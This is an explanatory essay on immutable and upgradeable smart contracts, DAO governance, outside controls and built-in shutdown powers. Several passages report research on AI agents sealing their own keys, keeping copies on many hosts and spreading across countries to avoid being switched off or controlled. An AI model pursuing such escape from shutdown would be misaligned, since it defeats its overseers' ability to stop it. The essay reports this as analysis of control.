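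Axios' *The case for unchanging DeFi protocols* (2023) reports a debate between people who run lending services built on smart contracts. Ian Harvey of Ajna Labs, which had built an immutable one, argued that its users know exactly what terms they are accepting, because no later vote can change them. Paul Frambot of Morpho pointed out that the biggest services have hundreds of risk settings, and said a token holder would need a doctorate in risk management to vote on them sensibly.

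Immutability also makes a contract easier to audit, because the auditor examines the only version that will ever run. An upgradeable contract's audit can be out of date after the next upgrade, and the auditor also has to consider what the key holders might do. Richard Pardoe, a co-founder of Liquity, told CoinDesk (2020) that auditors are wary of upgradeable code. But an immutable contract can still become unsafe after an audit, because the tokens it accepts, the oracles it reads and the other contracts it calls may change, and attackers may invent new methods.

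### Why suppliers might invest more

An immutable rule can also attract investment, because people will risk their money on a promise that nobody can break, which economists call a credible commitment. Suppose a supplier is considering buying disks for $1,000 to rent out through the storage organisation. The disks will last three years, cost $10 a month to run and have no resale value. The contracts pay $50 a month, so the supplier clears $40 a month, or $1,440 over 36 months. After subtracting the price of the disks, the profit is $440.

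Now suppose a manager can change the payment. Before the purchase, the manager has to offer enough to cover the cost of the disks. Afterwards the $1,000 is gone, and the supplier will carry on for anything above the $10 running cost. A manager who cuts the payment to $15 saves $35 a month without losing the supplier, who earns only $180 over three years and ends up $820 out of pocket. If $p$ is the probability of such a cut straight after the purchase, the supplier's expected profit is

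$$(1-p)\cdot 1440 + p\cdot 180 - 1000 = 440 - 1260p.$$

This is negative once $p$ is above about 35%, so the supplier buys no disks. Even if the manager is honest, the supplier cannot be sure that the manager, or a successor, will be. An honest manager would therefore gain by giving up the power to cut payments, because more suppliers would join.

But nobody can raise the payment either, which matters if the blockchain's currency falls. If it loses half its value just after the purchase, the monthly payment is worth $25 and the supplier loses $460. With a probability $q$ of such a fall, the expected profit under the immutable rule is $440 - 900q$. Suppose, to keep things simple, that any manager who did not cheat would make up the loss in full. The supplier should then prefer the immutable rule only if

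$$1260p > 900q, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > 0.71q.$$

If the currency has a 20% chance of halving, the supplier is better off with the immutable rule when the risk that a manager cheats is above about 14%. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation, depending on whether they distrust managers or currencies more. Nobody can cut the payment under the immutable rule, but the supplier may still go unpaid if customers leave and the treasury runs out.

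Companies solved a similar problem in another way. Tse (2020), in *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations and the Corporate Form*, explains that the large trading ventures of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries needed long-term investment, which partnerships could not secure. Company law let a business protect its capital from seizure and lock it in, so it could plan for the long term. Few people object to this lock-in, but it commits only the money. Directors can still decide how to spend it and shareholders can usually amend the company's rules, so investors got a promise they could believe without everything else becoming permanent.

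### Copying the code and leaving

Anyone who dislikes an immutable contract can decline to use it or launch a modified copy of its code, called a fork. De Filippi and Hassan note that copying code costs almost nothing, while copying a factory is expensive. Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, had released two new versions by the time of the 2023 debate, and Axios found all three in use. A trader needs an exchange for only a moment and can use a different version the next day.

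Immutability can protect the freedom to leave. If the storage organisation's vault lets customers withdraw unspent deposits and nobody can change its code, they can always get that money out. If managers could upgrade the vault, they could block withdrawals the day before announcing an unpopular change. This is a good reason to make the right to withdraw permanent, whether or not the other rules are.

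But a copy of the code comes without the original's customers, its treasury or the other contracts that refer to it. In the earlier switching example, almost half of a network of 10,000 had to move before anyone else would benefit from following. Paradigm acknowledges that this makes it hard for customers to leave, but expects a protocol that becomes bad enough to eventually lose out and die. That may be true, but customers who cannot afford to move could wait a long time for that to happen.

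Some advocates of unstoppable protocols try to make copying unattractive. *Hyperstructures Redux* (Horne and Axel, 2023) combines an essay by Jacob Horne, who works on the digital art marketplace Zora, with sceptical notes by Nick Axel, an architecture editor. Horne's "hyperstructures" are protocols that run for free and forever, under rules that no administrator can rewrite. He advises designers to charge no fee, so that no copy can be cheaper, and to gather so much money for trading that newcomers prefer to join. He expects one hyperstructure to emerge for each financial service, such as lending or exchange, and hopes that our grandchildren will use them. If he is right, people will be least free to copy and leave the protocols they depend on most.

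Horne would let the owners keep only the power to vote for a fee. He trusts them not to use it, because a fee would give competitors a reason to launch a free copy. Axel replies that designers should never count on people acting rationally. He also doubts that anything runs without maintenance, and suggests that the users may end up doing it.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Liquity accepted only plain ether as security for its loans. Later, many people began locking up their ether to help run the network in return for interest, and received a tradable token that represented it. Axios reports that Liquity had no way to accept the new token, which held back its growth until its team began work on a new version. Early borrowers still had the terms they had signed up for, so a defender of immutability would consider the missed growth acceptable.

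Some omissions do people more harm. De Filippi and Hassan discuss the software that stops people copying music and films. Copyright law allows some copying, for instance for teaching or parody, but programmers could not easily write those exceptions into code and generally left them out. Users therefore lost freedoms that the law gave them. Technically skilled users found ways round the software, and many countries then made bypassing it illegal. The storage organisation would have similar gaps. For example, a rule that deletes a file when the deposit runs out would also delete the files of a customer in a coma.

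Schneier (2019), in *Blockchain and Trust*, objects that blockchains merely shift some trust from institutions to technology, and that people have no recourse when the technology fails. Szabo would accept the first point but not the conclusion, because he thinks institutions fail too, and at greater expense. Their disagreement is partly about which institutions one has in mind. In December 2001 Argentina's government limited how much people could withdraw from their own bank accounts, and savers there might reasonably have preferred code with no exceptions. A customer whose bank refunds fraudulent payments and whose government insures deposits would give up much more by switching to such code.

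Buterin warns his own side against "neutrality maximalism", the belief that people should not do anything they cannot do with complete neutrality. He also says that a mechanism can be credibly neutral and still terrible. In doubtful cases, he advises making mechanisms easier to abandon, or letting them fade out unless people actively renew them.

### Constitutions and trusts that outlive their authors

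Users who sign up today can read the rules first, but their grandchildren may inherit a network that everyone around them already uses. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations inherit the benefits of earlier work as well as the burdens, and that regular expiry would unsettle government and property. He also thought that people consent to old laws by choosing not to repeal them. That last argument does not apply to immutable contracts, because people who cannot repeal a rule do not show consent by leaving it in place.

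Some constitutions contain clauses that nobody may amend. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity, democracy and the federal system in this way. Its drafters had seen the Nazis use legal powers to dismantle the previous republic. Supporters of such clauses say that they protect later generations, because a majority that abolished elections would take away everyone else's chance to correct its mistakes. Critics answer that they let past generations overrule the living, and that the drafters may choose the wrong things to protect. For example, the United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

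Unamendable constitutional clauses do not always hold, either. Honduras had an unamendable ban on presidents serving a second term until its Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won re-election two years later. This supports the defenders' view that constitutional promises are weaker than code. But German judges can interpret the protected principles when a new kind of case arises, and the Basic Law allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution. The only recourse for users of an unchangeable contract is a hard fork, which affects everyone else on the blockchain.

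A trust is a closer comparison for an organisation with a treasury. An owner hands property to trustees, who must manage it as the owner instructed, often long after the owner's death. Defenders of very long trusts say that owners should be free to decide what happens to their wealth, and that trusts protect the money from extravagant heirs and their creditors. Opponents fear that wealth will become more concentrated and that property will be stuck in outdated uses. English judges sided with the opponents and developed the rule against perpetuities, which in its classic form let owners tie up family property for no longer than roughly the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years.

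Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, ordered the income from most of his fortune of about £600,000 to accumulate until all of his sons and grandsons alive at his death had died. People calculated that the fund could reach tens of millions, and in 1800 Parliament restricted such accumulation. But lawyers' fees and poor management consumed so much that the fund had barely grown when the family divided it in the 1850s. The case supports the fear that one man's instructions can bind a fortune for generations, but it also suggests some caution about forecasts of endless growth.

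The law does allow some permanent arrangements. Several American states have abolished the rule against perpetuities and now allow family trusts to last indefinitely. Charitable trusts can usually last forever too, but courts can redirect the money if the original purpose becomes impossible. Lawmakers have worried more about trusts that nobody can revise than about Germany's unamendable constitutional clauses, perhaps because those clauses mostly restrict what officials may do, while a trust directs the use of a fortune.

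### A small tool and an organisation with aims

Defenders of immutability often extend claims about tools to organisations, but most of the successful examples are closer to tools such as exchange contracts. An exchange contract swaps one token for another at a price set by a formula. It does the same thing for everyone, and each user can judge the result at once. An organisation with a treasury has to choose how to use its money, and its aims may become pointless or harmful while people still depend on it.

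Aragon's *LQTY*, a profile of Liquity's token, notes that the service has no treasury and that its second version sends all its revenue straight to users. ChainSecurity's *Liquity LiquityV2Governance Audit* describes a separate contract that receives a quarter of the fee revenue and distributes it by vote. The designers kept the lending rules immutable but brought back voting because sharing out this money needed human judgement.

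Paradigm accepts this limit. It says that an organisation will probably need some form of governance to manage a treasury for the foreseeable future, because allocating funds is hard to automate. In Blockworks' *Variant's Walden advises crypto teams to opt for less governance*, the investor Jesse Walden similarly suggests keeping the part on the blockchain small and letting outsiders do the fine-tuning. The Defiant's *Paradigm Says Ethereum's Future Is at Risk Due To Slow Updates* reports that Paradigm also urged Ethereum's developers to release uncontroversial upgrades more than once a year, because it feared Ethereum would fall behind its competitors.

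The storage organisation has features of both. Its payment rule and its customers' right to withdraw work like a tool, and the arguments for immutability apply well to them. The reserve is different, because the founder had to decide in advance what the money was for. If she wrote a rule that spends it on recruiting customers, the contracts will keep paying recruiters until the reserve runs out, even after everyone has moved to a better service.

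## The view that people can still stop them from outside

A contract that nobody can edit still needs validators to run it, customers to pay it and suppliers to do its work. Any of them can refuse, and many of the companies they rely on have offices, licences and lawyers. People who take this view accept that the storage organisation's code is permanent, but they think outsiders can cut the organisation off from what it needs.

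Regulators already tend to take this view. *Crypto-asset Taxonomy for Investors and Regulators* (2026) observes that when no single party controls a token, regulators look less at its issuer and more at the firms that provide services around it.

### The people who run the blockchain

Validators have the most far-reaching control, although one of them acting alone can do very little. A validator who objects to an organisation can leave its transactions out of a block, but the next validator may include them. Ethereum picks a validator at random every 12 seconds to propose a block, so if a share $c$ of validators refuse a transaction, it waits on average

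$$\frac{12}{1-c}\ \text{seconds}.$$

If 90% of validators refuse, the wait is two minutes, and if 99% refuse, it is 20 minutes, which the storage suppliers could easily live with. But validators also vote on which blocks belong to the chain, in proportion to the ether they have deposited. If those with more than half of the deposits refuse to build on any block that contains a call to the storage contracts, such blocks drop out of the chain and nobody can use the organisation.

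A hard fork could go further and rewrite the contracts, empty the vault or refund the customers. Developers would have to write the new rule, and each node operator would decide whether to install it. If the network split, exchanges and other businesses would choose which branch to treat as the real one.

Sometimes only a fork can repair a contract. *SoK* (2026), a study of the threat quantum computers pose to stablecoins, discusses immutable contracts that approve payments by checking a kind of digital signature such computers could forge. The owners cannot install a better check, so only the blockchain's community can fix the problem, by replacing the function that does the checking.

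On some blockchains, the operators can freeze or restrict users' funds without a fork. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (2025) reported that its researchers had examined 166 blockchains and found code for doing this in 16. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites the same research as finding that another 19 could add such code with fairly small changes. A founder who wants an unstoppable organisation therefore has to consider the blockchain's code as well as the organisation's own.

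### Data and dollars

An organisation that relies on an oracle gives power to whoever runs the oracle. The operator can stop reporting, and the contract will then either halt or carry on with an old price, depending on how the programmer wrote it. Immutability increases the operator's power, because if the programmer fixed the oracle's address in the code, nobody can switch the contract to another oracle.

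Stablecoin issuers, the two largest of which are Tether and Circle, have a more direct power. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) points out that the issuer's own smart contract has to process every transfer on the blockchain, although people often describe these payments as passing straight from one user to another. If the issuer adds an address to the contract's blocklist, the tokens held there cannot move. The issuer does not need the validators' consent, and it can block an immutable contract's address as well as a person's. According to Allen and colleagues, Circle and Tether both freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask them to.

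Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain* that AI agents mostly pay in stablecoins because the prices of other cryptocurrencies fluctuate too much. Most agents' payments today therefore depend on a company that can freeze the money, whereas no company can freeze an agent's ether.

### Getting in and out

Suppliers have to pay for electricity in ordinary money, and customers have to buy ether before they can spend it. Most of both groups use an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually has to check who its customers are. Exchanges can refuse deposits that come from a particular contract, and so can companies that keep customers' keys for them.

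Customers also need a way to reach the contracts. Most use a website that prepares the transaction and passes it to a node, often one that belongs to a gateway company such as Infura. The website's owner can take it down, the company that registered its domain name can withdraw the name, and the gateway company can refuse to pass on calls to a given contract. These steps don't change the contract, and anyone who runs a node can still call it, though a customer such as a hospital administrator is unlikely to do so.

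Hosting companies can switch off whatever runs on their servers. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud service took the exchange Coinbase and several other cryptocurrency platforms offline within minutes. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running, Wu notes, because their nodes do not depend on any one host. Hosting companies therefore have much more control over the businesses around a blockchain than over the blockchain itself. European financial supervisors have begun to treat the large hosts as a source of risk, and in late 2025 they named 19 technology companies as critical providers to the financial sector. No company is on the list for selling access to AI models yet, and Wu thinks it is an open question whether any should be.

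Courts and prosecutors can order any of these people to act if they can find them. In the United States, guidance from 2013 treats businesses that exchange or issue virtual currency as money transmitters, with the legal duties that brings, but not people who only use it. Allen and colleagues explain that regulation has therefore applied mainly at the points where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that keeps its own keys and pays other agents directly may never pass through one of these points.

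Prosecutors have also pursued the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency hard to trace. According to Allen and colleagues, the argument is that the offence lies in continuing to run the service, not in having written immutable contracts. A founder who deploys the storage contracts and leaves would then be legally safer than one who stays to maintain the website. If courts accept this argument, founders will have a legal reason to abandon their creations, which would make it harder to keep anyone responsible for them.

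### What a wallet gives an AI agent

Allen and colleagues list the claim that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions, and they think it confuses two meanings of "autonomous". Companies that sell wallets for agents often make this claim, on the grounds that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and survive on its own.

AI researchers call an agent autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. Allen and colleagues call this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous if people cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Modern AI agents have a lot of intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy. Giving an agent a wallet adds neither, because the agent does not become cleverer and whoever runs its model or its server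 can still switch it off.

The agent gains the ability to trade and pay without a person approving every step, but ordinary payment companies can offer that too. Allen and colleagues accept that blockchain payments are harder to suppress than bank payments, but this protects the payment and not the agent that makes it.

Some developers are looking for other ways to give agents the independence they lack. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes networks that sell the use of AI models by smart contract, so an agent doesn't need an account with a model company. It also describes secure hardware in which an agent can generate and seal its own keys, so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot read them or sign in its place. The owner of the machine can still unplug it, so the agent also needs copies elsewhere.

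There may be fewer places to put those copies than the networks claim. One of them, io.net, lists 327,000 computing devices, but Wu found that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The larger figure includes old registrations and fake ones from 2024.

A recent experiment shows that "unstoppable" can have a narrow meaning. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) presents an agent on a public blockchain. On 2 August 2026 its developers permanently gave up the power to upgrade its programs, and since then neither they nor the operator of its host computer have been able to change the rules for updating its record on the blockchain. But anyone who holds the agent's key can act as the agent, and people can still misdirect it by feeding it harmful data in the correct form.

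### The storage organisation under pressure

If a government, a coalition of hospitals and several large companies all wanted to stop the storage organisation, some outside controls would affect it much more than others, because it charges in ether, has no oracle and has suppliers around the world.

| Who acts | What they do | Effect on the storage organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Node operators | Adopt a hard fork against it | Halts it, and could refund deposits |
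| Validators with most of the deposited ether | Reject blocks that contain its transactions | Halts it for as long as they keep this up |
| A minority of validators | Leave out its transactions | Delays payments by seconds |
| Oracle operators | Stop reporting | None, because it uses no oracle |
| Stablecoin issuers | Freeze its balance | None, because it holds ether |
| Exchanges | Refuse ether that comes from it | Shrinks it |
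| Websites and gateways | Stop serving its customers | Keeps out most new customers |
| Hosts and model providers | Close suppliers' accounts | Removes suppliers who rent servers, including AI agents |
| Courts | Order suppliers to stop | Removes those within reach |

The organisation would have been much easier to stop if the founder had paid its suppliers in a stablecoin. She might reasonably have done so, since they lose money when ether falls. The stablecoin's issuer could then have frozen the whole treasury in one step, leaving the suppliers no reason to continue. Protecting an organisation from currency swings tends to give a company the power to stop it.

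Pressure from exchanges would work slowly. In the earlier example, a supplier paid $1,000 for disks that last three years, spent $10 a month to run them and earned $50 a month. Suppose the large exchanges refuse the organisation's ether, and suppliers have to sell it elsewhere at half the market price, so they receive $25 a month instead of $50. Suppliers who already own disks would carry on, because $25 still covers the running cost. But nobody would spend $1,000 on new disks, because they would earn only $15 a month after running costs, or $540 over three years.

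Over the next three years the disks wear out and suppliers leave, so each remaining supplier receives a larger share of the payments. If there were 1,000 suppliers at first and customers keep paying as before, it becomes worth buying disks again once about 660 are left, because each then earns around $76 a month, or $38 after the discount. The organisation would have lost a third of its suppliers because of the exchanges, but it would still be running.

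Losing customers would hurt the storage service more. If the website disappears and ether becomes inconvenient to buy, few new customers will arrive, and some existing ones will fail to top up their deposits, so the contracts will delete their files. Hospitals would lose records, and so would people storing stolen ones. Careful criminals would probably be the last to leave, since they have the strongest reason to learn to use the contracts directly. Most outside controls harm legitimate and criminal customers alike in this way. Only a fork could target particular files or refund particular people, and it would need the agreement of operators who have never used the service.

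### Whether the controls can be avoided

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents, which earn the money they need and run without a human sponsor. They accept that such control makes these agents harder to run and less visible, but say that it "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent can spread its copies across several hosts and countries, and because it has its own wallet, it doesn't depend on any one sponsor. They think legal liability is limited too, because it deters people a court can identify but may not deter someone who releases an agent anonymously, out of ideology or curiosity.

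They also argue that agents could matter even if they were rare, since malware and blockchains began on the fringe. This is a good reply to concerns about crime, because one agent can defraud thousands of people, but a much weaker one to concerns about lock-in. In the switching example, users left a small network on their own when a better rival appeared, but they did not leave a large one. If outside control keeps such networks small, it removes most of what makes them hard to leave.

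The remedies that Qu and colleagues propose themselves rely on outside control. They suggest that courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, and that hosting companies could watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental. They also discuss giving agents a limited legal personality so that victims have somebody to sue, though they worry that developers would use it to avoid liability.

Marino and Juels make a similar argument about money. They agree that governments can exert control where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, but users can move to exchanges and stablecoins with weaker checks, or to countries with little regulation. An agent could learn to do the same. They add that as more businesses accept stablecoins, people may no longer need to swap them for ordinary money.

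That last change would weaken the exchanges but strengthen the issuers, who can freeze a token wherever it goes. Marino and Juels reply that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite this power, which suggests that issuers use it too seldom or too late. They concede that such controls would make the harms they describe less severe. Among other defences, they propose that stablecoin issuers require evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint check, before allowing an unusual payment, though this would not work against an agent that holds only ether.

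### Whether the people in control would act together

The number of people who must agree differs greatly between controls. A stablecoin issuer can act alone. Validators need more than half of the deposited ether on their side. A blockade by exchanges or hosts is the hardest to arrange, because any one that refuses can serve everyone the others turn away. If 50 exchanges each have a 95% chance of cooperating, and decide independently, the chance that all of them do is only about 8%. Shared laws would raise that figure, and a single remaining exchange could charge suppliers a high price, but a complete blockade is unlikely.

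Speed also depends on how many people must agree. Elem and Talmon studied 52 emergency interventions on blockchains with verified timings. Where a few key holders could act alone, they typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes. Committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and decisions that needed a vote or a fork took days or weeks. A hard fork on Gnosis Chain, a smaller relative of Ethereum, took about 30 days. The storage organisation has no key holders or committee, so people who wanted to halt it would have to use the slowest method. The delay would be a serious problem during a theft, but less serious when ending an arrangement that people had regretted for years.

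It is harder to judge whether outsiders would be willing to intervene. Elem and Talmon find that communities demand intervention during a crisis but regard the same power as a back door at other times. Validators may also fear that their own ether will lose value if they become known for blocking contracts. The interventions in the study were mostly responses to hacks and faults, where there were clear victims and nearly everyone wanted the money back. Exchanges, hosts and validators would be divided over stopping a storage network that hospitals use every day, because some would have customers who depended on it and some might keep their own backups there.

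## The view that limited powers to amend and shut down should be built in

Exchanges, hosts and validators could act more easily against a harmful storage organisation if its founder had given somebody a recognised way to stop or repair it. Many designers and some lawmakers want founders to build in such a power. They share the defenders' fear of managers who cheat, so they rarely propose giving one person full control. They suggest splitting the power among several people, delaying its use, restricting it to a few actions or letting it lapse after a time.

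### Replacing the rules behind a fixed address

In an upgradeable contract, customers usually deal with a proxy contract, which holds the money, the records and the address of a second contract that contains the rules. When a customer calls the proxy, Ethereum's DELEGATECALL instruction runs the second contract's code as if it belonged to the proxy, so the code can change the proxy's records and spend its money. To amend the rules, the holder of the admin key deploys a new rules contract and writes its address into the proxy. The deposits stay where they are, and customers keep using the same address.

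If the storage organisation's checker had been behind a proxy, the founder could have dealt with forged proofs without replacing the vault and everything that depends on it.

The same key would also let her block withdrawals or install rules that send her every deposit. A designer could keep the deposits in a separate immutable contract that always allows withdrawals and releases only a limited sum each day to the replaceable part. The key holder could then use an upgrade to steal a few days' payments but not the whole vault.

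Seneviratne (2024), in *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"*, notes that upgrades let programmers fix bugs without closing a contract, but add complexity and may cause security problems. For instance, Ethereum stores a contract's records by position. If the old code keeps the price in the first position and the number of customers in the second, and the new code expects the reverse, the contract will charge the number of customers as its price.

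Programmers can also lose the power to upgrade a contract. In one popular version, the upgrade function is itself one of the replaceable rules. If a programmer installs new rules without that function, the contract becomes immutable, even if no one intended it.

### Votes and waiting periods

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, popularised a way to remove the admin key from any one person's control. It made a timelock contract the administrator, and the timelock accepts calls only from another contract that counts token holders' votes. Each proposal contains the exact calls that would carry it out. If the proposal passes, the timelock stores those calls with a date before which nobody can run them. Compound's original code set a minimum delay of two days.

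Anyone can read the stored calls during the delay, so a customer who objects has time to withdraw. But if the change repairs a fault that thieves had not noticed, publishing it may show them where to look.

Lee and Fricotté (2024) warn in *DAO Token Transferability* that voting brings its own dangers when anyone can buy governance tokens. Newcomers may have different interests from existing members, a few people may collect most of the votes, and outsiders may bribe voters. They cite a finding that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power in ten major DAOs. They discuss restricting the sale of tokens, which would make a takeover harder but the tokens less attractive to investors.

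Low turnout makes a takeover cheaper. Suppose a DAO's tokens are worth $50 million, its treasury holds $20 million, and members with 10% of the tokens usually vote. An attacker who buys slightly more than 10%, for a little over $5 million, can pass a proposal to send himself the treasury even if every regular voter opposes it. His purchases would push up the price, but it could rise a lot before the attack became unprofitable. A timelock gives customers time to withdraw their own deposits, but no member can withdraw the treasury, which belongs to the organisation as a whole. To protect it, somebody would need the power to cancel the proposal during the delay.

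### The power to stop but not to change

A pause guardian is a person or small group who can immediately halt parts of a contract but cannot rewrite it. Compound's guardian can stop new deposits, new loans, transfers and forced sales of borrowers' collateral, but it cannot stop customers from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. It also cannot restart anything it has stopped, because that requires a vote.

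The code for this is simple. The contract stores a yes-or-no value, which the guardian can change, and checks it before running a sensitive function. Seneviratne recommends separate keys for pausing and restarting, and new keys after each use, because a thief or saboteur who controlled the switch could disrupt the contract. The power to pause also gives governments and rivals someone to pressure, though a guardian with Compound's limits can at worst stop new business.

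Pausing suits a lending service better than a storage service, whose suppliers have to keep working during the pause. If the guardian stopped all payments for nine days, the self-sovereign agent that earns $30 a day and spends $28 would need $252 to keep its servers running, which is more than four months' profit. Agents without savings would disappear, along with their customers' files. The founder might therefore let the guardian refuse new customers and block unusually large payments, but not stop routine ones. Someone who forges proofs of storage could still collect money, because those payments are routine.

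### Time to repair and time to leave

A designer has to choose how quickly changes can take effect. Repairs should be quick, but customers need a long warning in case a change is a theft.

Suppose that a fault in the vault lets a thief take 0.5% of the remaining deposits every hour. After $t$ hours, the share he has taken is

$$1 - 0.995^{t}.$$

The customers lose about 1% if a guardian pauses the vault after two hours, and about 66% if they have to wait nine days for a vote to take effect (two days' notice, five days of voting and two days in a timelock).

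Now suppose attackers have won a vote to install rules that seize the deposits. Each day before the rules take effect, a fifth of the remaining customers hear the news and withdraw, so the delay that was ruinous in the first case now protects them.

| Delay before a change | Deposits lost if the change is a repair | Customers still inside if the change is a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1% | 98% |
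| 2 days | 21% | 64% |
| 9 days | 66% | 13% |
| 30 days | 97% | 0.1% |

No single delay works well for both faults and hostile votes. If the two are equally likely, a delay of about six days gives the smallest average loss, but a fault still costs 51% of the deposits and a hostile vote affects 26% of the customers. The results are far better if a guardian can pause the vault within two hours and every other change has to wait 30 days. A fault then costs 1% of the deposits, and a hostile vote affects almost nobody.

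The drawback is that the vault may stay closed for a month while the repair is pending. Leaving withdrawals open, as Compound does, would partly solve this, but not if the fault is in the withdrawal function itself. In that case the guardian must choose between locking up customers' funds and letting the thief keep taking them.

The example also makes the guardian's job easier than it often is, since real thieves often empty a contract in a single transaction. A designer can slow them to the pace in the example by capping withdrawals, say at 0.5% of the remaining deposits per hour. But the cap also slows honest customers. At that rate, no more than 66% of the deposits can leave in nine days, so a founder who adds a cap also has to lengthen the timelock.

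### A council for repairs that cannot wait

Some organisations cannot stay paused for long, so they let a small group change the rules without delay. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, has a security council of 12 people. Token holders elect half of them every six months. In an emergency, any nine members can change the network's contracts immediately, but they must explain their action afterwards. An ordinary vote on such a change takes more than a month.

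Requiring nine of a council's twelve members to sign makes it hard for a few corrupt members to steal, but it also means that nine must respond in an emergency. If each member independently has a 90% chance of answering a call within an hour, at least nine will answer about 97% of the time. If the chance is 70%, for example during a holiday, that drops to about 49%.

If a council can change the rules immediately, customers have no time to leave and must trust its members completely. Nine members could install rules that take everything. The members are publicly known, which makes them easier to hold responsible but also easier for a court or a criminal to threaten.

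L2BEAT, a group that rates networks like Arbitrum, tries to limit this. It reserves its highest grade for networks whose council can act only when the contracts detect an error, such as a contradiction between two proofs that should agree. Users must have at least 30 days to leave before any other change they might not want. This works well for a network whose errors are mathematical. The storage contracts could also detect contradictory proofs, but no proof would show that a file contained stolen medical records.

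### Closing down and paying out

MakerDAO, a lending service since renamed Sky, had a built-in way to shut down. Its borrowers lock up collateral such as ether and receive DAI, a stablecoin. In the version that MakerDAO launched in 2019, holders of its voting token could deposit their tokens in a contract, and once it held 50,000 of them, about 5% of the total, anyone could trigger an emergency shutdown. The contract destroyed the deposited tokens, so holders had to give up their tokens permanently to make a shutdown possible.

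A shutdown stopped new borrowing and fixed a final price for the collateral. Suppose a borrower had locked up 0.1 ether and created 100 DAI, and the final price was $1,500 per ether, making the collateral worth $150. The contracts set aside $100 worth of it for DAI holders, and the borrower took back the rest. Holders could then exchange their DAI for a share of the collateral set aside.

This protected customers against voters as well as faults. If someone bought enough tokens to loot the system, a small minority could close it first and return most of the money. But the same minority could end a service that nearly everyone wanted to keep. In a shutdown, DAI holders also exchanged a token worth a dollar for ether, whose price moves. If ether fell by a fifth before they claimed and sold it, they got $80 for 100 DAI.

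MakerDAO could return nearly everything because nearly everything it held was on the blockchain. The storage organisation could refund its unspent deposits in the same way, but its customers care more about their files. A useful shutdown would stop accepting new customers and keep enough in reserve to pay suppliers for another 90 days, so that hospitals would have time to retrieve their records.

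Programmers used to have a blunter method, Ethereum's SELFDESTRUCT instruction, which deleted a contract's code and data and sent its ether to a chosen address. It could strand any other tokens the contract held. Seneviratne considered the instruction's future uncertain and reported a proposal to remove it because a single use could alter an unlimited number of stored records in one block.

In March 2024 Ethereum restricted it instead. The instruction now deletes a contract only in the same transaction that created the contract, and at any other time it just sends the ether away. This applied to existing contracts too. If a founder had built a kill switch around SELFDESTRUCT in 2020, using it after the change would have emptied the contract of ether but left the code running for anyone who called it. The people who run Ethereum had changed what the contract's code did without editing the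 contract.

### A veto for the people affected

Token holders and customers are often different people. Lido pools customers' ether, uses it to help run Ethereum and gives them a tradable token in exchange. Holders of a separate token vote on Lido's rules. Until 2025, customers who disliked a decision could only leave, which took time because Ethereum limits how fast validators can withdraw their ether. In September 2025 the queue to withdraw was more than 40 days long.

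Lido's answer, dual governance, lets customers delay the voters. Customers who object to a decision lock their tokens in a special contract. Once it holds 1% of all customers' tokens, the decision has to wait at least five days, and the wait grows with the share $s$, measured in percent:

$$T(s) = 5 + 40\cdot\frac{s-1}{9}\ \text{days}, \qquad 1 \le s \le 10.$$

If 4% of the tokens are in the contract, the wait is about 18 days, and at 10% it is 45 days. If the share is still 10% or more after that, the voters' decisions cannot take effect until the objectors have their ether back.

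The delay is short for changes that nobody minds and long for those that many people oppose, whereas a fixed timelock sets the same delay for every change. Customers can lengthen the delay without outvoting anyone, but they cannot impose changes of their own.

But holders of 10% can also block a change that the other 90% want. An exchange that keeps tokens for thousands of clients might reach that share without asking them. A repair could also get stuck, so Lido added a committee to break deadlocks, another small group that customers have to trust.

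### Powers and contracts that run out

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, so some designers give them an end date. Lido has a committee that can pause withdrawals, but only once and for a limited number of days, after which withdrawals resume automatically. If the committee doesn't use this power, it lapses after about a year, and the token holders have to decide whether to grant it again. A corrupt committee could therefore delay withdrawals for some days but could not block them permanently.

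But designers cannot know when a power will be needed. Many pools on Balancer, an exchange, could be paused in an emergency only within a fixed period after launch. In November 2025 thieves exploited a fault in pools that were several years old, some of which could no longer be paused.

A whole contract can also expire. The storage organisation could run for five years and then wind up unless its customers renewed it, much as Buterin advises for doubtful mechanisms and Jefferson proposed for constitutions.

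The founder would still have to decide what happens if most customers do not vote. If renewal needs the support of half of all customers, and only a tenth of them vote, a popular service will close by accident. If renewal needs only half of the votes cast, the service could continue for decades because a few suppliers vote every five years to protect their income. She could reduce the first risk by asking customers to renew the service whenever they top up their deposits, so that paying would also count as a vote. That would leave out people who are harmed by the service but do not use it.

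### Contracts that allow a breach or a reversal

In *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (2016), Bill Marino and Ari Juels asked how to reproduce in code the tools that contract law provides for changing or ending agreements. Under contract law, an agreement may give one side the right to end it early. The two sides may also agree to change the terms, or to cancel the deal and return what each has received. A court may cancel a contract or correct its wording.

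Some of these are easier to imitate in code than others. A right to end early needs only a function that one side can call, and a change by agreement needs only a function that requires both signatures. Cancelling and returning the money works only if the contract still holds it. A court's order needs a person or a key to turn it into a transaction. In each case the programmer has to include the function before deployment, when the parties may not expect a dispute.

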